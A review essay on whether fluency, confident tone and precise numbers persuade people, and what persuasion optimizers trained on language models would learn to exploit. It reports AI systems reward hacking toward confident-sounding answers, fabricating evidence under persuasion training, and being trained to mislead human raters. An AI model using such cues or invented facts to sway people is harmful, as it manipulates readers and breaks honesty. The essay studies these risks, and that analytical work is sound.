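# Fluency, confident tone and precise numbers in AI persuasion

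## The three cues, and what a persuasion optimizer is

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do with a message. Much of a message's effect comes from its facts and arguments, but some can come from its form. Psychologists have closely studied three features of form: how easy the text is to read, how confident the writer sounds, and whether the numbers are round or precise. Developers can now train language models on records of which messages persuaded people, so it matters which features this training rewards.

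Suppose a city leaflet urging cyclists to register their bikes includes this sentence: "Of the bicycles that thieves steal in this city, about a third eventually make their way back to their owners." A copywriter could rewrite it in several ways.

- Easier to read: "About a third of the bikes stolen here get back to their owners."
- Surer in tone: "Without any doubt, of the bicycles that thieves steal in this city, about a third eventually make their way back to their owners."
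- More precise: "Of the bicycles that thieves steal in this city, 32.7% eventually make their way back to their owners."

None of these versions explains where the figure comes from. Adding "police checked every theft report from last year" would do so, giving the reader a reason to believe the figure. A cue is a feature of a message that affects belief without adding a reason for the message's conclusion.

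The line blurs most with the number. "32.7%" rules out 31% and 35%, which "about a third" allows. If the writer knows no more than before, the narrower claim is also less likely to be true. A reader who believes it more must be inferring something about the writer, presumably that someone has counted, and that inference is often reasonable. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) gives the example of two guesses at the height of Mount Everest, 9 km and 8,925 m. The second is closer to the paper's reference height of 8,844.43 m. But a reader who takes it as a measurement expects it to be within half a metre of the truth, and it is off by 80 metres, while "9 km" suggests only a height between 8.5 and 9.5 km, which is correct. In the paper's experiment, people's more precise answers did tend to be somewhat more accurate, although the few participants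 who always answered to the last digit made larger errors than the rest. Precision is informative only when speakers vary it with what they know.

Tone and ease of reading are also loosely informative, because people who know a subject tend to sound surer and coherent text tends to be easier to read. All three count as cues because a writer can change them without learning anything new. To isolate a cue, an experimenter holds the evidence fixed and varies only the form, which is harder than it sounds. In the leaflet, the word "about" is a hedge, so the rewrite with 32.7% sounds surer as well as more precise. Comparing "33%" with "32.7%" would be a cleaner test of precision.

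Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to perceive, read or understand. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, distinguishes perceptual fluency, which depends on features such as typeface and contrast, from conceptual fluency, which depends on the message's complexity and the reader's prior knowledge. In Schwarz's account, people notice the ease but are bad at telling where it comes from. Someone judging a claim may ask whether it fits with other knowledge, is coherent, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can answer each question slowly by checking, or quickly by relying on how smoothly the claim reads. Repetition can also make a claim read smoothly. The illusory truth effect is the rise in a statement's rated truth after people have encountered it before.

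The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often (Price et al., 2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*). *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen, which requires that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their knowledge and that listeners weigh what they hear accordingly. The heuristic works well when two friends are choosing a restaurant, since both want the better meal and the one who has heard good reports will sound surer. It fails with a used-car dealer, who may know more than the customer but wants something different. It also depends on calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. In writing, confidence shows mostly in word choice. Hedges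 ("perhaps") weaken a claim, boosters ("clearly") strengthen it, and maximizers ("completely") make it absolute.

The precision effect is the tendency of a precise number to influence people more than a nearby round one. In the standard example, from Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, people hear that a shop charges either $29.75 or $30 for an item and guess what the shop paid for it. Their guesses stay closer to the price when it is precise. Zhang and Schwarz explain this through the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of conversation. Speakers should give as much detail as the listener needs but no more, and should say only what they have grounds for, so listeners infer that the extra digits matter and that the speaker has grounds for them. On this account, precision should have less influence once the listener doubts the speaker's competence or good faith. Janiszewski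 and Uy proposed a different mechanism, in which people adjust from a precise number on a finer mental scale, so the same number of steps covers less distance. Finer units can also suggest precision, as Zhang and Schwarz (2012) argue in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*.

The three cues overlap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes research in which people inferred an adviser's confidence from how precise the adviser's numbers were, which would make precision partly a form of confident tone. Precision can also reduce fluency, because multi-digit numbers take more effort to process. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) examines this effect. The "32.7%" in the leaflet may make the writer sound better informed but also make the sentence harder to take in.

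### What studies measure

Studies of these cues measure four main outcomes. Rated truth is how true a statement seems to a reader. Rated credibility is how believable or expert the message or its source seems. Belief change is how much a person's agreement with a position changes, and action is what the person then does, such as signing, donating or buying.

A gain on one of these may not carry over to the next. A cyclist may rate the 32.7% figure as truer than "about a third" but keep the same opinion about registration, because that opinion depends on the fee. Another may find the leaflet highly credible but not change their opinion, because they already agreed with it. A third may come to agree but never register, because the form takes twenty minutes.

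Ratings can also mislead people choosing between messages, even if those who rate a message as more convincing are the ones whose views it changes most. That correlation is across people, but choosing between messages requires a correlation across messages. Suppose leaflet A has an average rating of 6 out of 7 and shifts its readers' views by 2 points, while leaflet B has an average rating of 5 and shifts them by 3. Within each leaflet's readership, the people who gave higher ratings may well have changed their views more, but anyone who picks the leaflet with the higher average rating still picks the less persuasive one.

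Studies of AI systems provide direct evidence on the step from belief to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), language models talked to UK adults about real petitions, using 15 combinations of model and prompting method. How much a combination increased support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with how much it increased signing (r = 0.05). Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies found no reliable correlation either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over professional canvassers in changing attitudes extended to real charitable giving. These findings are compatible, because one persuader can beat another at changing both opinions and actions even if knowing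 which technique works best for opinions does little to predict which works best for actions.

### Two units of effect size

Laboratory studies of cues usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Suppose one group reads the bicycle claim in clear type, another reads it in faint type, and both rate its truth from 1 to 6. The average ratings are 4.2 for clear type and 4.0 for faint, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group. Then d = (4.2 − 4.0) / 1.0 = 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the clear version gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the faint one about 56% of the time, against 50% if the type made no difference. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for researchers, calls these benchmarks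 arbitrary and notes that a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal for an intervention that reliably reduced suicides.

Studies of political and AI persuasion more often report percentage points (pp). People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the effect is the average rating of those who got the message minus the average rating of a control group who did not. If the leaflet's readers average 54 on "the city should require bike registration" and the control group averages 50, the effect is 4pp. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 25, that is d = 0.16.

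Effects given in percentage points can be misread in two ways. When the outcome is an action, they measure the change in the share of people who take it. If 12% of the control group register their bikes and 20% of the leaflet's readers do, the effect is 8pp, but that doesn't mean anyone's agreement rose by 8 points. The second confusion is with relative figures. "25% more persuasive" compares one effect with another, so it can describe a message that moves people by 5pp when another moves them by 4pp.

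### From message testing to reinforcement learning

A persuasion optimizer is any process that generates messages and keeps or reinforces those that score best on a measure of persuasion. It need not involve AI, and the people running it don't need a theory of why those messages score best.

The simplest kind of persuasion optimizer is message testing. A campaign produces several advertisements, shows each to a random group of people, compares their answers with a control group's and pays to broadcast the winner. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments from US campaigns, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Testing helps only to the extent that some advertisements persuade better than others. Among the 2018 advertisements, the average effect on vote choice was 2.3 percentage points, and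 the standard deviation of the true effects was 1.4 points, the corrected figure given in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

Testing every message on people is slow, so the next step is to train a model, called a reward model, to predict the score a message would get. In best-of-k selection, a language model drafts k replies, the reward model scores them and the system sends the one with the highest score. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which people had reported their opinions before and after talking to an AI. At each turn of a new conversation, the reward model was used to choose among at least 12 candidate replies in one study and 20 in another. They did not change the language model that wrote the drafts.

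A little arithmetic shows what this kind of selection can and cannot do. Assume that the candidates' true effects and their predicted scores both follow bell curves. The average gain from sending the top-scoring reply is then

gain = ρ × σ × m

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects among the candidates, ρ is the correlation between predicted score and true effect, and m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.6 for 12 candidates and 1.9 for 20. If σ is 1pp and ρ is 0.5, choosing among 12 replies gains about 0.8pp and choosing among 20 gains about 0.9pp. The same formula works for any feature of the text. Replace the true effect with, say, sureness of tone, and it gives how much surer the chosen replies will be than the average draft. So selection favours whatever varies among the drafts and goes along with a high score, whether or not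 it moves the reader. A cue that every draft already contains in equal measure offers selection nothing to work on.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model that writes. The model produces text, receives a score and undergoes a small adjustment that makes high-scoring text more likely, over many rounds. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that Meta deployed for advertisers. They took past advertisements that differed only in their text, marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on these pairs. They then trained the writing model to maximize

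reward − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × length

where β and α set how heavily each penalty counts. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write advertisements that were too long. Nobody had asked for length; training had found it.

### What the optimizer scores

The score can come from three main signals. People's belief change, the signal in the best-of-k experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is closest to what the word persuasion means, and also the most expensive, since each data point needs a person who answers questions before and after. (Meta's click rates measure an action instead, and Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily.)

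Raters' judgments cost less to collect than measurements of persuasion. In the usual method for training chatbots, raters choose the better of two responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Nobody asks the raters whether they changed their minds. If they prefer answers that sound sure, the training will reward sounding sure, even if the developer has no interest in persuasion.

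The easiest signal to obtain is the belief of a simulated listener, a second language model that stands in for the audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trains a small model to persuade a somewhat larger one. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) bases the reward at each turn of the conversation on the change in the simulated listener's belief, which it calculates from the raw scores the listener model assigns to possible next words. It is doubtful that such a listener resembles a person. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found that language models agreed only slightly better than chance with real people about which replies had changed those people's views. Training against a simulated listener could therefore miss a cue that works on humans, or reinforce one that works only on the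 simulation.

A persuasion optimizer might find cues first because they are easy to vary, since a model can drop a hedge or add a decimal to any draft. Facts and arguments may persuade people more, and researchers disagree about which the optimizer would end up favouring. Cues seem to help falsehoods as much as truths. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, the same photograph of the singer Nick Cave made one group readier to accept that he was alive and another group readier to accept that he was dead. Facts should favour the true side, but only if the persuader is limited to real ones. Claim density, the usual measure of how much factual material a message contains, is the number of fact-checkable claims in it, including false ones.

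## Four views of what an optimizer would find

Researchers have argued for four answers to this question, though few of them were writing about persuasion optimizers. Those who study reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score without producing what the developer wanted, write mostly about chatbots and reasoning models. Psychologists write about human listeners, and communication researchers write about campaigns and health messages. Applying their arguments to a persuasion optimizer takes some extrapolation, but each argument leads to a testable prediction.

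### Cues first

The same cues can be used on any topic. A writer can delete "perhaps" from a message about bicycles, vaccines or income tax, but a good argument for bike registration requires some knowledge of the subject and is useless on other topics. Changing the tone also leaves the stated facts unchanged, so a developer who penalizes false claims may not catch it.

Persuasion data are noisy, so it matters how many topics a cue works on. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 topics, with 20 conversations on each, and people's belief changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The model sounds sure in half of the conversations, which adds 1 point on every topic. Comparing the two sets of 10,000 conversations gives a standard error of 20 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect the 1-point effect. Now suppose that on one topic a particular argument adds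 5 points and appears in half of the 20 conversations. Comparing ten conversations with ten gives a standard error of about 9 points, which is too large to detect the effect. Training would reliably reinforce the tone but not the argument, even though the argument's effect is five times as large.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a similar mechanism in models that solve problems: "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant". The developer rewards the model for correct answers and for putting its answers in a box. If the problems are too hard, the model can earn only the formatting reward, so it learns to give confident, well-formatted wrong answers.

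The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) partly blames the reward model, which has to compress many qualities of a text into one number. Length is easy to represent and often goes with quality, so it gets more weight than subtler qualities such as concision. Training then amplifies the features that are easiest to manipulate. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) calls such features shortcuts, includes tone among them, and compares them to the backgrounds that an image classifier may rely on instead of the object in the picture. *DynaCF* (2026) adds markers of confidence to the list. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the strongest claim about tone. It argues that human raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one, so training on their choices teaches models to assert rather than hedge.

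One gap in this argument is that a habit of stating facts is as general as a habit of sounding sure. A model can learn to put three relevant statistics into any message, and the evidence that this works would also accumulate over all 1,000 topics. The arithmetic above therefore favours cues over particular arguments, but not over arguing in general. The need for knowledge is also less of an obstacle than the boxed answers suggest, because a large language model already has plenty to say on most public issues.

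An optimizer that lacks real evidence can make some up. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors and persuade a simulated juror. They write that rewarding belief change alone leaves training free to favour "whichever high-reward behaviors are easiest to discover and exploit". This is nearly the same as the cues-first argument, but one of the behaviours that grew most was fabricating evidence. An invented fact is no harder to produce than a confident tone, and it is not a cue, because it gives the listener a reason, though a false one, to believe the conclusion.

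The cues-first view would be hard to defend if an optimizer that scored messages by how much they actually changed people's beliefs soon raised claim density but left tone and readability about where they started. The drafts would need to have varied in all three, so that the optimizer could have selected for any of them.

### Facts first

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, argue that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories because the AI supplies relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. They attribute its advantage over a human to its "informational facility". Believers may name any of a great many theories and have their own reasons for holding them. Even a well-informed person knows only a small part of the counterevidence that might come up, while a language model can respond specifically to most of those reasons. Other possible explanations are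 that people defer to a machine they think is neutral, or that the warmth, patience or fluent prose of the conversation persuades them.

This fits a Bayesian account of belief. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a theory, or odds of 4 to 1, and then learns something that is four times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Their odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. Evidence that bears directly on a person's own reasons can change their belief that much. Rewording the same evidence more smoothly should have almost no effect, unless the listener can infer something about the speaker from the wording.

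In the experiments, telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning sharply weakened the effect, and no other change detectably weakened it. Costello and colleagues conclude that a large effect does not depend on rhetorical skill, which they define as arranging words persuasively without changing the substance. They also suggest that people might do about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. If they are right, an optimizer would keep selecting the drafts with the most relevant evidence, because no other difference among the drafts matters as much.

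They do not claim that cues have no effect. The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and precise claims together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a fact from the effect of stating it precisely. The experiment could also detect only large differences, so it could have missed a cue that adds one or two points. An effect of that size on every topic would be enough to support the cues-first argument.

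The "facts first" view is safer as a prediction about claim density than about accuracy. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

Two results would count heavily against this view. One is an experiment that held the facts and arguments fixed and found that polish alone changed people's views about as much as evidence does. The other is an optimizer whose gains in persuasion remained after someone removed the factual claims from its messages.

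### Cues as signals

Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that listeners want true information, but speakers want to produce some effect on them, and a falsehood may do that better than the truth. If people believed everything they heard, they would be easy to exploit, and listening might stop being worthwhile. Yet people depend on one another for much of what they know. Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough that both sides benefit from communication on average, and call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance.

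People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a good deal. The paper compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people pass close to strangers without worrying but keep track of where others are heading and pay more attention when someone looks aggressive or distracted. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners monitor them in this way.

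Listeners can be vigilant about the source of a message or its content. They judge the source by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before, and vervet and rhesus monkeys ignore alarm calls from an individual that has raised several false alarms (though they may just treat those calls as noise). Listeners judge content by checking a claim against the beliefs that come to mind in understanding it. Arguments help a speaker persuade a vigilant listener, who can see that the conclusion follows without taking the speaker's word for it. So on this view, as on facts first, good arguments should persuade. This view also explains why cues persuade and when they should stop.

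Confidence persuades because it is a form of commitment. A speaker who sounds sure has more to lose if the claim is wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants tended to follow the confident adviser, but after the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident one more.

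The explanation for precision comes from Grice's maxims, which are norms of conversation. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give the right amount of detail (the maxim of quantity), have grounds for each claim (quality), be relevant (relation) and be easy to understand (manner).

Zhang and Schwarz illustrate the reasoning with a marathon. One person reports the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes and another as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Of 45 people asked which report suggested a close race, 82% chose the second. Hundredths of a second would be irrelevant if the runner-up had finished minutes later, so a listener can infer that the race was close. The inference depends on the speaker having chosen to include them. When a computer program supplied the price in Zhang and Schwarz's shop experiment, the precise figure had no more influence than the round one.

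The maxims also cover confident tone, since a speaker who follows the maxim of quality will not sound surer than the evidence allows. They help less with fluency, because clear writing shows that the writer followed the maxim of manner but is little evidence that the claim is true. If readers cannot tell where a feeling of ease comes from, as Schwarz argues, they will find it hard to discount that feeling.

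If an optimizer adds decimals to every guess, precision stops being a sign of knowledge, and listeners who notice should stop giving weight to decimals. But they may not notice, since a cyclist who reads that 32.7% of stolen bikes get back to their owners will probably never learn the true figure. An optimizer that measures belief straight after each message is also not penalized for the trust it erodes, because the lost trust affects whoever speaks next. So on this view an optimizer may well find such cues early, but they should lose their effect as people gain experience of them.

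Politics gives some reason to doubt that this happens quickly. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, agree that supporting a confident leader makes sense when confidence is a sign of competence. They also describe an "arms race" in which politicians try to sound surer than their rivals. Politicians would gain little by joining it if voters quickly discounted inflated confidence.

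Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that chatbots may not trigger people's vigilance at all. People discount an advertiser's superlatives because anyone could write them and the advertiser obviously wants a sale. A chatbot's fluent, helpful answer looks like an expert's work, and the chatbot has no visible stake in whether the user believes it. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would in a person, since a language model produces them very easily. This is a hypothesis, and Maynard allows that people may learn to adjust, as they did with advertising.

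The signals view is wrong if people still respond as strongly as before to a source's confident tone after repeatedly seeing that source make errors, or after learning that a machine adds the confidence automatically.

### No general lever

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed research on 30 choices a message writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or use stronger language. Most made little difference on average, and for nearly all of them, the form that was better on average could plausibly do worse the next time it was used. They advise writers to pick the better form anyway and "play the odds", without expecting much.

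O'Keefe and Hoeken caution that small differences between messages do not show that messages are weak, since two leaflets can both persuade people well with little difference between them. The conditions studied so far, such as the audience or the kind of message, have seldom made a feature's effects much larger or steadier, though researchers often hope that the right conditions will make an inconsistent feature reliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken leave open the possibility that subtler conditions, or combinations of three or more, might do better.

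Some researchers recommend polite, hedged corrections of misinformation because people may engage with them more, while others recommend direct ones because hedging might cast doubt on the correction. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, found that the style made very little difference, and an optimizer comparing styles could find the same.

An optimizer could still do well in such a world, because it doesn't need a rule that holds everywhere. Suppose a confident tone adds 3 points on half of all topics and subtracts 3 points on the other half. A reviewer who averages over the topics finds no effect, but a model that has learned which topics are which gains 3 points on each by sounding confident on the first half and tentative on the second. Learning this takes a lot of data for each topic: with the same standard deviation of 20 points as before, a 3-point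 difference is twice its standard error only after about 700 conversations. An optimizer should therefore find tricks that work on the topics and audiences where it has plenty of data but fail on new ones.

A feature that increased persuasion in almost every setting would refute this view, and adding more evidence to a message may be one. In the review, it was one of only two choices whose likely range of effects was entirely above zero. That supports the facts-first view and suggests a more defensible claim, that no cue works in almost every setting.

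### Where the views part

The size of a cue's effect on people matters less to the dispute than its consistency across topics. The cues-first argument works even with a one-point effect, as long as the sign is the same on most topics, because training can then pool the evidence. If the sign varies by topic, the pooled effect shrinks towards zero and the optimizer has to learn the cue's effect on each topic separately.

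If the facts-first view is right, cues should add little once the content is fixed. If cues are signals, how much they add should depend on the listener, because a speaker's confidence is more useful to someone who can't easily check the claim than to someone who can inspect the argument. When a winning message both contains more facts and sounds more confident, we can't tell which feature made it persuasive unless someone varies them separately.

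The signals view differs most clearly from the others in what it predicts about feedback and suspicion, but only studies that follow people over time, or tell them something about the source, can test those predictions. A study that measures belief once, after one message from an unfamiliar source, would give the same result whether the cue exploits a lasting weakness in human judgment or is a signal that people have not yet learned to distrust.

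The last point is what the optimizer scores. Most of the writers who expect cues to win have raters and reward models in mind, while *Just the Facts* measured people's beliefs, so both could be right about different optimizers. Reward models also differ in how they score tone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that they tend to penalize expressions of uncertainty, even in correct answers. But *reward-lens* (2026), in a test with only two pairs of texts, found one reward model that favoured confidence and another that penalized it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a dataset labelled by an AI judge, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length.

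Automated judges can also differ from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than human raters did, and *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that casual, assertive objections could sway language models more than fully reasoned ones. Changing the score can change what training produces. When *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) rewarded correct answers instead of raters' approval, the answers became more accurate, but the explanations generally failed to convince people.

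## Fluency: does text that is easy to read seem truer?

Smooth writing raises an optimizer's score only if it changes the judgments that make up that score. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how it could change a human reader's judgment. Suppose someone reads that the ice cream cone comes from the USA and dates from 1924. Few people know whether this is right. The sentence is slightly easier to read if the print is clear or if the reader saw it last week. The reader notices the ease but not its cause, and takes it as a sign of having seen the claim before. Familiar claims are often true, so the reader leans towards believing this one.

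There is some evidence for each step. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated questions faster and were more inclined to answer "true". In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) describe two findings that point to familiarity as the middle step. In Bacon's (1979) study, people rated statements as truer when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. Parks and Toth (2006) varied how easy the lettering was to read, and the statements that felt more familiar also seemed truer. In a review of earlier work in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) report that people tend to discount the ease of reading when they detect where it comes from.

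### Learning that ease means truth

People may read ease as truth because the two usually go together. Silva and colleagues argue that because there is one correct date for the invention of the ice cream cone and many wrong ones, people should hear the correct date more often than any particular wrong one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* offers a formal model in which believing repeated claims more makes a person's beliefs more accurate, if the source is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a friend who is right nine times out of ten, and makes each error independently, tells you something that seemed 50% likely. The odds that it is true rise to 9 to 1, and to 81 to 1 if the friend says it again on another occasion. In an experiment, the repetition adds no such evidence, because the researcher simply shows the same sentence again.

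If people learn the link between ease and truth, they should be able to unlearn it. Unkelbach (2007) had participants judge easy statements, such as that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and told them after each one whether they were right. All the true statements appeared in faint colours, which are harder to read, and all the false ones in strong colours. When participants then judged obscure statements, they rated the faint ones as more likely to be true. They may have come to distrust ease in general, because they also began to favour new statements over repeated ones.

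In an experiment with 45 students, Silva and colleagues showed that the link between ease and perceived truth was harder to reverse when repetition made the statements easy than when colour did. In a second experiment they varied colour and repetition together, and students who had learned to distrust statements in strong colours did not transfer that distrust to repeated statements. People can apparently tell the two kinds of ease apart when they meet both at once.

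The learning account also assumes that true statements feel easier to read than false ones, and five experiments with 712 participants tested this. Participants rated true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct calculations easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. Familiarity with the statements did not explain the difference. But when participants did not know whether a statement was true, its truth made no difference to how easy it seemed. Statements therefore feel easier when they match what people already believe, so a popular misconception should feel easy too. Someone whose beliefs are mostly right can learn from experience that easy claims tend to be true, but ease will not help them judge a claim they know nothing about.

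Referential theory, a rival explanation, treats the feeling of ease as a by-product with no causal role. It holds that reading a claim links its concepts in memory (ice cream cone, USA, 1924), and that the claim later seems true because those links exist and fit together. If ease were instead a quick rule of thumb that people override when they have time to think, a deadline should strengthen the effect of repetition. In an experiment with 70 students, about half had only 650 milliseconds to answer. Overall, students judged 61% of the repeated statements true and 51% of the new ones, and the deadline did not change the gap. This fits referential theory, although the statements were so obscure that the students without a deadline may have had little to think about.

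The disagreement matters for persuasion because an optimizer can polish its sentences without repeating any claim. If repetition makes claims more believable by linking concepts, even a large repetition effect is poor evidence that smoother wording does the same.

### Repetition and legibility

Repetition is the best-studied way of making a claim easier to process. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis that pooled 51 studies of whether repeated claims seem truer. Silva and colleagues give the number of studies as 70 and report the meta-analysis's average effect as d = 0.49.

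A much larger meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Its *Supplementary Information* gives a plain average effect of 0.57, measured as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small adjustment for sample size. But small studies found larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if researchers mostly publish small studies when they succeed. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which means a repeated statement is rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. The most precise studies cluster around the corrected figure, which makes it more credible.

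The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. If they judged its truth, the effect was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. If they did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was, the effect was 0.42. When something marked the statement as false at first viewing, repetition on average made it seem less true. The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for plain statements (0.41). Someone arguing with a chatbot about politics is probably judging its claims from the start, so the lower figures may apply better.

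Other results suggest that repetition is more useful to a persuader. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in its effect between true and false statements. Paraphrases worked at least as well as exact repeats, though only 16 of the 366 effects involved them. However, the gains soon diminish, and in research with up to 27 repetitions, the largest increase came at the second encounter, according to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*. Ye and colleagues also excluded studies that asked about agreement or belief instead of truth, so their estimate does not show how much repetition would change an opinion.

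Prior knowledge also limits the effect, though researchers disagree about how. Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raises belief even in statements people know enough to reject, and proposed a model in which fluency takes priority over knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found that the earlier data fit the opposite model, in which knowledge takes priority, about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell the models apart, favoured the second model.

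Legibility is closer than repetition to what most people mean by text that is easy to read, but its effects on judged truth are less consistent. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people rated statements as truer when their colour stood out from the background, with an effect of d = 0.13. At that size, the clearer statement gets the higher rating about 54% of the time. Parks and Toth's figure of 0.12, often quoted beside it, is for an interaction between legibility and another factor. Legibility had no significant effect of its own in their study. Silva and colleagues also list larger effects, of 0.51 from Hansen and colleagues (2008) and 1.09 to 1.65 from Unkelbach. Unkelbach's come from the experiment with the feedback training, so they probably reflect how quickly people pick up a rule more than how they normally read.

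Reviewers of the paper by Ye and colleagues warn in its published *Peer Review File* against concluding that the look of a text matters less than its meaning. Changing a statement's colour may make less difference to how easy it feels than repeating it does. To compare the two kinds of fluency, a researcher would first have to match them on felt ease.

### Effects of wording

A language model seldom controls the colour or typeface of its text, but it chooses the words. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) is the usual source for the claim that rhyme makes a statement seem truer, but few persuasive messages rhyme. The choice between "more" and "less" is a more practical example. "Recycling paper has more impact than recycling glass" and "Recycling glass has less impact than recycling paper" make the same comparison, but Hoorens and Bruckmüller (2015) found that people believe the "more" version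 more readily. When they asked people to judge comparisons between men and women, such as which sex is more likely to own a pet fish, people answered "true" 42% of the time when the statement used "more" and 30% of the time when it used "less" (d = 0.43).

Hoorens and Bruckmüller attributed this to fluency, since "more" is the more common word and the sentence should be easier to process. Skylark (2021), in *More is easier?*, tested this explanation in nine experiments with 5,643 participants. The effect appeared again for statements about the environment, with British and American participants and with several response formats, but not for every set of statements. When it appeared, people read the "more" sentences faster, and the difference in reading time accounted for part of the difference in agreement; reading times hardly differed when the effect was absent. This pattern supports the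 fluency explanation, but warning people not to rely on how easily the sentences read made no meaningful difference, which counts against it. Skylark concludes that fluency is probably one cause among several.

A gain of 12 percentage points in "true" answers is large for a change that adds no information, but a persuader cannot know in advance whether the effect will occur with a new set of claims.

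Researchers have also studied how easily things come to mind. In the original experiments, Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they were. Recalling a few is easy, and that ease should make people feel more assertive, even though recalling many gives them more evidence. By the same logic, a message that asks readers for one reason to support a policy might be more persuasive than one that asks for ten.

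The ease-of-retrieval effect is now in serious doubt. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled the research and estimated an effect of about d = 0.4 after correcting for publication bias. But when Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated 12 experiments on a large, nationally representative sample, only the assertiveness study, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. A preregistered replication by Groncki and colleagues (2021) also failed. The blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* traces much of the discrepancy to seven data points in the meta-analysis, each from fewer than ten people. Giving larger samples more weight brought the corrected estimate to almost exactly zero. The post's own meta-analysis of published studies also produced an estimate near zero. Of those studies, 83% had significant results, although the strength of their evidence implied that only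 about 8% of all such tests should succeed.

The correction that produces these near-zero figures can underestimate a real effect, and according to the post, ease of recall may influence some judgments, such as how expensive a shop seems. Still, two large failures to replicate are stronger evidence than many small successes. They do not directly undermine the findings on reading, which used different methods, but they remove what was once a leading example of people treating a feeling of ease as information.

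### Ease is relative

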